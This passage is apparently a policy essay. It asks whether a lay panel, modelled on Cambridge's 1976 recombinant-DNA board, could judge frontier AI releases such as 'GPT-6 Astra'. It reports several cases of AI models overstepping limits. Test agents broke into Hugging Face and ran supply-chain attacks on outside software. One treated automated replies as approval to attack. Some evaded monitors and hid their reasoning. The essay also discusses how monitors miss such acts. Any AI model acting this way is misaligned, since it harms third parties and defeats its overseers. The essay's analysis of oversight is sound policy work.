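| Privacy and user controls on wearable AI devices | 300 in the United States and 250 in India | Meta |
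| AI agents, which plan and act on a user's behalf | 503 in the United States and India | Meta, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft |

The forum on agents took place in November 2025. Academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing papers for balance and accuracy, and some of them also answered participants' questions as experts. This is better than letting the companies write the papers alone, but those experts were partly defending material they had approved.

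Participants liked the idea of agents doing repetitive or low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for complex medical or financial ones. They became more open to riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy and asked for approval before finishing an action. Requiring approval seems sensible because it works even if you can't predict the agent's mistakes, much as the EK2 rule worked whatever the foreign gene did. But it protects people much less if they get used to clicking "yes".

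Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists two guiding questions: how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Both assume that the companies will build agents. A participant could ask for more safeguards, but neither question asked whether a particular agent was too dangerous to release. Meta says the results help companies understand what people expect, but it does not name any product that the companies changed.

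In November 2023 a smaller British panel came closer to the subject of severe risks. Connected by Data, a campaign group, recruited eleven members of the public for a People's Panel on AI. They spent several days at events held alongside the government's AI Safety Summit, where ministers and companies discussed the dangers of the most capable models. The panel recommended, among other things, a global body to govern AI that would include citizens. Its members attended as observers and were not asked to rule on any model.

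### Judging a particular tool

The closest match to the Cambridge board's task is a 2025 project by Nesta, a British innovation charity, which asked the public whether the risks of two AI tools were acceptable. One was Consult, which the government's AI Incubator built to analyse responses to public consultations. The other was Magic Notes, which the social enterprise Beam developed to reduce social workers' paperwork.

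Nesta ran 36 workshops across the UK with 281 people, including some who use social care. Participants watched videos, discussed the tools with experts, weighed the benefits against the risks and recommended safeguards. Nesta then summarised their confidence in each tool on a label for public sector staff. Both developers accepted every recommendation, a better result than most citizens' panels get.

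This is evidence that laypeople can set conditions that a technology's developers find workable. But the developers had little to lose by agreeing, and none of the recommendations seems to have stopped either tool. Beam and the AI Incubator, which made the tools, also had people on Nesta's advisory group for the project that assessed them, whereas Sullivan had kept Harvard and MIT off the Cambridge board.

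Participants ended up with more trust in the public sector's use of AI, which Nesta counts as a success. That is a success only if the tools deserve the trust, and the workshops might also raise trust in bad tools. Nesta could test this by running the workshops on a tool with a known serious flaw, described somewhere in the evidence, and seeing whether participants rated it lower.

The possible harms also differ greatly in size. A tool that badly summarises a social worker's meeting could seriously hurt a family, but staff can correct the record and stop using the tool. The board's critics had warned of an epidemic that nobody could reverse.

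### Has any panel had to accept or refuse a severe hazard?

These panels have mostly stated preferences about how people should use AI and who should govern it. None of them decided whether a company should train or release a frontier model that might help someone build a weapon or might escape its developers' control, and no other lay panel appears to have done so.

AI developers rarely ask outsiders which risks are acceptable. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they mostly decide this by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards. The paper notes proposals to let the public inform these decisions, for example through panels that represent different groups.

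A threshold of this kind stands in for risk without specifying how likely a harm is or how bad it would be. The paper contrasts this with Britain's nuclear regulator, which treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. If ten plants run for 40 years, the first figure means about a 4 percent chance of a death over that period and the second about 0.04 percent. Residents can argue about numbers like these much more easily than about a statement that a model has reached a certain level of skill in biology, unless someone also explains what is likely to follow.

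Many developers now also use marginal risk, the extra risk a model adds to some baseline. They choose different baselines, so the same model could look safe or dangerous depending on the comparison. The public has had no say in the choice of baseline.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded developers' written safety policies against risk management standards. One framework, evidently Google DeepMind's, scored 10 percent on consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk. The graders found no evidence that the company had asked the public, but gave partial credit because it draws on research and information that companies share with each other.

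Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society should bear and to reviewing whether institutions acted properly. She would leave the diagnosis of technical incidents to specialists, who can work quickly and handle sensitive information. Kantrowitz and Mazur wanted a similar division of labour, and hers has the same weakness. The Cambridge board's best decisions, such as requiring a weakened host, depended on judging both the evidence and how much risk to accept, and it is hard to see how Xiyue would have divided them between residents and specialists.

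Other plans are about AI in general. In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on how the country should respond to AI's effects on sectors such as education and health care, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Connected by Data also acts as interim secretariat for the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make citizens' deliberation part of international AI governance.

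*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for giving a lay panel some power over frontier models. A hundred randomly chosen Americans would spend three months learning about AI and then serve for two years. They would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values a model should follow. A company would have to train its model on one of the three to win certain federal contracts.

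The council would have a much better chance to learn than the Swiss assembly did, though experts in government and industry would write its training materials. But a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would judge the hazards instead of the council. The agency would first check that none of the constitutions posed "undue risks", and would later test the models trained on them.

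## Could a lay panel judge the risks of frontier AI?

The Cambridge board had a hard job, but the circumstances of 1976 helped it:

- Scientists had published their work on K-12, and anyone could read the NIH guidelines.
- Opponents of the research worked at the same universities and wanted to testify.
- The federal rules gave the board a detailed proposal to criticise.
- The question concerned one kind of laboratory in one city.
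- The moratorium gave the members time to learn.
- The city could refuse.

A panel on frontier AI in late 2026 would have weaker versions of the first five, and no American city or state currently seems able to give it the last.

### What a panel could read

Harvard announced its laboratory in 1976 with a classified advertisement that did not mention recombinant DNA. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was far more open when it released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarises the launch in seven points that most adults could follow with a little help. In one of them, OpenAI admits that Astra is better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before it answers) and less likely to put incriminating information there. These changes make Astra's misbehaviour harder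 to catch.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the published account of Astra's safeguards summarises an internal report that also contains details attackers could use. OpenAI's leaders relied on the internal report when they decided that the safeguards were good enough. A panel would have only the published summary unless OpenAI chose to share more.

When the Cambridge board heard a claim about K-12, a critic at another university could check it, because many laboratories kept the strain. Nobody outside OpenAI can examine Astra with its safeguards switched off unless OpenAI provides that version. OpenAI gave early versions to several outsiders, including SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and Irregular, a security company. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also tested Astra before its release. But in 2025 AISI described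 its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as "ongoing voluntary collaborations", so a company could presumably withdraw if it disliked the results.

### The developers' own rules

By late 2026 Congress had done little about AI. President Trump signed an agreement with AI companies at the end of September, but according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), its steps are voluntary and it largely lets the companies police themselves. New York Governor Kathy Hochul and some other governors have moved to impose reporting and transparency standards.

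A panel would therefore mostly have to examine rules that the developers wrote for themselves. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. A model also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. The definition is clear, and a panel could ask whether a model meets it.

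The standard for releasing such a model is much vaguer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company believes that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". That wording gives a board member no number to calculate with, whereas NIH's EK2 limit could be used to estimate what a spill would release.

### Dissenters who have left

George Wald and Ruth Hubbard criticised Harvard's laboratory while they worked at Harvard, whereas the dissenters who testified about AI to the New York City Council on 5 October 2026 had recently left Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They described a reckless culture of companies racing to build technology they did not know how to control. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, told the council that on the current path humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI.

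People who have left can speak more freely, but what they know goes out of date. Hubbard could find out what was happening in her own building that week. Coxon can describe how Anthropic worked when he was there, but a panel meeting in six months would need someone else to describe how it works by then.

One bill before the New York council would protect employees and some contractors who report dangerous AI practices. Another would let members of the public file complaints and keep a quarter of any money the city recovered. According to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*, the largest fine in a related bill is $25,000 per violation, so the reward for reporting a violation would be at most $6,250. An engineer at a leading AI company is unlikely to risk a career for that, so protection from retaliation probably matters more than the money.

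### The power to refuse

Cambridge could regulate P3 research because the work happened in a room that an inspector could visit and the health commissioner could close. Software is harder for a city to control. The New York bill with the $25,000 fine would make it unlawful to market, sell or deploy certain models in the city unless an outside party had validated them and a human operator could shut them down. That would affect what New Yorkers can buy, but it would not stop a company from training a model in another state or protect a New York hospital from an attacker using the model elsewhere.

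The council had not passed any of these bills when it held the hearing, so it had little to offer companies or threaten them with. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta sent representatives. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also develops AI, did not, despite a subpoena from the council. According to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*, the company said it wanted to work with the city but would not attend, and the city is taking legal action. Sullivan's board had no subpoena power, but the moratorium gave Harvard and MIT a reason to cooperate.

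### A pause without a panel

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its isolation and monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August.

The Cambridge moratorium lasted seven months and ended once elected councillors had a report to consider, whereas OpenAI ended its pause when it was itself satisfied. OpenAI's pause was useful, but it gave outsiders little time to examine anything. The company classed Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it two days later, so a panel meeting twice a week, as the Cambridge board did, could have held one session at most in between. OpenAI had said in August that it could not rule out the Critical level, but even a panel appointed on 1 August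 would have had only about 28 hours of meetings before the release at the Cambridge board's rate of six hours a week.

### New York's hearing and Cambridge's

In 1976 Vellucci demanded zero risk and was given probabilities. In New York, by contrast, the council speaker, Julie Menin, asked each company to quantify the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance of a catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 percent because none of these was remotely acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

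Dwyer was right that nobody has the data to produce an honest figure, and that no city should accept even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. But what a city should do still depends on the size of the risk. If the chance were 20 percent, the only sensible response would be to stop, whereas at one in a million, better monitoring might be enough. The council was left with one witness who thought disaster more likely than not and another, Dwyer, who would not guess, a situation similar to the one councillors faced in 1976.

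She also told the council that OpenAI should not train a model without "an extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control. That standard is more useful than a number and close to the Cambridge board's standard of safety beyond all reasonable doubt, and it came from the company that would have to meet it. A panel could write it down and spend the next four months asking whether the company had met it.

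The New York council had no such panel. All 51 members sat for the hearing and had ten bills to consider, on subjects from whistleblowers to a "kill switch". A hearing can expose an evasive witness, but it cannot give members a hundred hours to follow up. David Clem, one of the Cambridge councillors in 1976, told GBH News that handing the issue to a committee had "neutralized it by slowing things down, having a process".

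New York City says its hearing was the first of its kind in the world. Philadelphia's council had held a hearing on AI a year earlier, but it covered the city government's own use of the technology. Cambridge hosted a town hall in 2025 to discuss a future shaped by AI, but Cambridge Day mentions no proposal for residents to accept or reject. In June 1976, by contrast, people at City Hall were arguing about a specific P3 laboratory. Bob Neer, who helped write Cambridge's 1981 rules, said "I don't see why not" when asked whether residents could have a civil conversation about a new technology today.

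### Judging GPT-6 Astra

Suppose a government had appointed nine residents in September 2026 and asked them whether OpenAI's conditions for releasing Astra were adequate. This is about as close as frontier AI comes to the question Sullivan gave his board, since there was one product, one company and a written set of precautions. OpenAI had published the main ones:

- OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests. It refused 91.5 percent of them in a set of tests designed to trick it, compared with 59 percent for Sol.
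- Separate software screens conversations and blocks dangerous answers.
- Only a small group of testers could use the most advanced hacking abilities at first, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. OpenAI planned to extend access to vetted security staff later.
- A monitoring system reads Astra's reasoning and actions while it works, and can pause or end a conversation.

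OpenAI also published evidence that Astra was better behaved than Sol. In one test, it gave both models extremely difficult security tasks and planted a shortcut they weren't allowed to take. Sol made a serious attempt at the shortcut more than half the time, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

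On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, AISI published a test with contrary results. It ran the models in a simulated security exercise with their hacking safeguards switched off and counted how often they carried out supply-chain attacks on software outside the exercise. Such attacks reach their victims through software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, Sol in 6.3 percent and an older model in none.

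Astra behaved much better than Sol in OpenAI's test and more than four times worse in AISI's. Both results can be correct, because the tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. A model can learn to avoid one kind of shortcut and still overstep in a situation its training did not cover. OpenAI made a similar point on 9 September, when it revised the system card to stress that a clean result in its tests does not show that Astra will behave reliably in other settings. A panel that had read only the first version would have missed the added emphasis.

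Krimsky's way of sorting claims in 1976 would have helped the panel here. Its members could have asked who ran each test, what the tester stood to gain, and how closely the test resembled ordinary use. AISI has no product to sell, but the models it tested ran without the safeguards customers get, and they may have behaved differently because they detected signs of a simulation. OpenAI's large simulation used realistic tasks, but the company has an obvious interest in the result. A careless panel might have wrongly concluded from the AISI figure that Astra attacks strangers' software in nearly a third of its jobs.

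A hired statistician could have answered some of the other questions. If AISI ran each model 48 times, for example, the percentages would mean that Astra attacked 14 times and Sol 3 times, a gap that would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The 54,000 simulated tasks are harder to interpret. If Astra did something disastrous once in a million tasks, the simulation would have missed it about 95 percent of the time (0.999999⁵⁴ ⁰⁰⁰), yet if customers gave Astra ten million tasks a day, it would happen about ten times daily.

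The monitoring system is supposed to catch most of these. The calculation looks like the one for a spill:

harmful actions that get through = tasks × fraction in which the model oversteps × fraction that the monitor misses.

If Astra did ten million tasks a day, overstepped in one in a million, and had a monitor that missed a tenth of the oversteps, one harmful action a day would get through. Multiplying the rates is fair in a P3 laboratory, because a bacterium's hardiness doesn't affect whether the air lock leaks. Astra's two barriers may be less independent. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded. If Astra hid its reasoning in exactly the tasks where it overstepped, the monitor would miss all ten oversteps. OpenAI stresses that it saw this mainly when it told the model to evade, so the worry is as much about what a later model might do unprompted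 as about Astra.

The questions before the panel fall into groups according to who could answer them.

| Question about Astra | Who could settle it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whose risk counts? | Lay members | An attack could hurt people who have never used an OpenAI product. Whether they should bear that risk is a question of values. |
| How strong must the case for safety be? | Lay members | No test result can set the standard. |
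| Which witnesses deserve trust? | Lay members | They can ask what each witness gains, and who has admitted something awkward. |
| Do the results from OpenAI and AISI conflict? | Lay members with hired advisers | Someone has to compare how the two tests worked. |
| On some connections that software developers use, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot stop Astra. Does this matter? | Lay members with hired advisers | An independent engineer could explain what a customer can do through them. |
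| How often does the monitor miss something in real use? | Insiders | Only OpenAI has the records. |
| Does the internal safeguards report contain bad news that the summary leaves out? | Insiders | Few people outside the company have read it. |
| Would Astra behave the same way if it could not tell it was in a test? | Nobody yet | AISI treats this as the main limitation of its results. |

The last question resembles the one about K-12 in the gut, which the Cambridge board avoided having to answer by requiring a weakened host. The panel could have looked for similar precautions. In AISI's test, Astra often requested permission before it attacked and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The flaw in this arrangement is obvious without expertise, and the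 panel could have required that only a person may approve actions outside the task. That alone would not have been enough, because Astra still attacked occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say exactly what was in scope.

A more valuable condition would have been that the panel hear from AISI before Astra's release. AISI had tested Astra by then, so a panel with the power to hold the release could have insisted on this. Someone who knew nothing about computers could have thought of it. A reasonable panel would probably have approved Astra on OpenAI's terms without AISI's evidence. That evidence would have given the panel good grounds for tighter limits on unsupervised work, though not obviously for a ban, since OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block the behaviour AISI saw.

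The panel might also have objected to its charge, because several of the year's known accidents happened during testing, which conditions on release would not have covered. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation. Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations during security tests, after a mistake left a test environment connected to the internet. In the summer, AISI ran one security challenge 122 times, and in 10 of the runs agents acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of those actions. OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but they can't prevent accidents in testing if the company tests its models without them. Sullivan's charge had a similar gap, since it did not cover research at P1 and P2.

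### The case for asking residents

Ahead of the hearing, Menin made a democratic argument in CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony*, saying that if companies can warn the public about their own technology, they can answer directly to the city's 8.5 million people. Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University who helped write a play about the 1976 hearings, thinks people weigh the prospects and risks of new technologies in familiar ways even when the technologies differ. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* presents this as a reason to look again at Cambridge, although Campos does not propose a panel for AI in that article.

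The argument for a lay panel is strongest when the decision is whether to accept a risk for someone else's benefit. OpenAI's leaders decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough. They may have been right, but they stood to gain from the release, and the people who would suffer most from a serious attack had no part in the decision. Jonathan King, the MIT biologist who testified in 1976, said that an expert who publicly promises there is no danger is "the last person that I am willing to trust". OpenAI does better by that test than the scientists King had in mind, because it published Astra's weaknesses along with its strengths, but it still judged its own safeguards.

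Developers can also be slow to notice their own accidents. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face a week after it happened. A lay panel would not have noticed it sooner, but it might have asked beforehand how long the company would take to detect such an incident, as the Cambridge board asked where Biogen's drains went. One of the New York bills could require city agencies to report AI safety incidents within 24 hours.

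The best evidence for leaving these decisions to the developers is how OpenAI behaved in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) told the public about the growing risks of developing and testing such models. The company then delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and classed the model at its own highest level of danger. A company that only wanted to sell the product had reasons to do none of this. But nobody could have objected if OpenAI had paused for two days instead of two weeks, and a less careful competitor would have been free to skip the pause altogether. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told CBS that companies need to agree on safety standards and perhaps on the pace of releases, and that this requires government involvement.

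### Pace

The speed of change in AI is a discouraging argument against using a lay panel, though it applies to experts too. PhillyVoice's *City Council committee holds first hearing on artificial intelligence use in Philadelphia* (2025) quotes Melissa Scott, the city's chief information officer, as saying that anyone who claimed to be an AI expert would be lying, because the technology could be different in three months. The Cambridge board took more than four months, so the technology could change before a similar panel finished its review.

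News from December 2026 supports her. AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released that year would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that a newer version of Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI had released this version two weeks earlier. A panel that began reviewing the original Astra on 1 September and took as long as the Cambridge board would have reported in mid-January, at least a month after a stronger model had come out.

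This is a serious problem, but it is at least as bad for the experts. The people who built Zero Energy were among the best-informed in the world, and their prediction was wrong. A panel could partly avoid the problem by focusing on conditions that do not depend on the model, as most of the lasting conditions in Cambridge did not. "No release until an outside tester has reported" would have applied to both versions of Astra without any new work by the panel. Someone would still have had to meet to decide whether the tester's report was alarming enough to refuse release. That suggests a standing body, closer to the Cambridge Biohazards Committee than to the review board.

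The December test also shows how much a panel would miss if it relied on the news. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error gave both models more access to the network's internal systems at the start than AISI intended, although no login details. Engadget's article leaves this out. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but he is still worried enough to call for urgent action. A panel would need someone on its staff to read AISI's own account.

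### Secrecy, distance and the better-prepared side

OpenAI is right to keep some of its evidence from the public, since a detailed list of a safeguard's weak points would help attackers. Panels can deal with this to some extent. Cambridge has allowed closed sessions since the board's time, and OpenAI already shares its most sensitive biological scenarios with selected outsiders for feedback. A government could give a few panel members or advisers the same access and let them tell the others whether the public summary was fair. The others would have to trust them, as the Cambridge members may have trusted Brusch, but that is still better than having to trust OpenAI.

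A local panel's limited reach is a harder problem. KSAT notes that governors have limited power over a technology that crosses state lines and national borders, and a city has less. Branton made the same objection in 1976. Cambridge's rules did spread to its neighbours, but that took decades. A national panel would match the risk better. In December, days before a safety summit due at Buckingham Palace, the British prime minister said it was time to draw a clear line to keep people in control of AI. A panel could help decide where that line should go, and Britain already has an institute that could supply the evidence.

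A lay panel would face companies that are very good at presenting their case. Most of what it could read about Astra came from OpenAI, including summaries of what SecureBio and Irregular had found. Irregular, for example, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while OpenAI's own experts reported that Astra had broken into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI may have tested harder, or the two may have meant different things by "hardened". A panel could call Irregular's staff as witnesses and ask them about the difference, and about anything OpenAI's summary had left out.

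The panel could also pay for its own tests. AISI's median successful run of Zero Energy with the newer Astra cost $168, so 12 runs would cost around $2,000, although building the network took five months of expert work. Getting the version of the model without its safeguards would be harder, because only OpenAI can provide it. The panel could ask for it, but OpenAI would not be under a moratorium that it could get lifted by agreeing.
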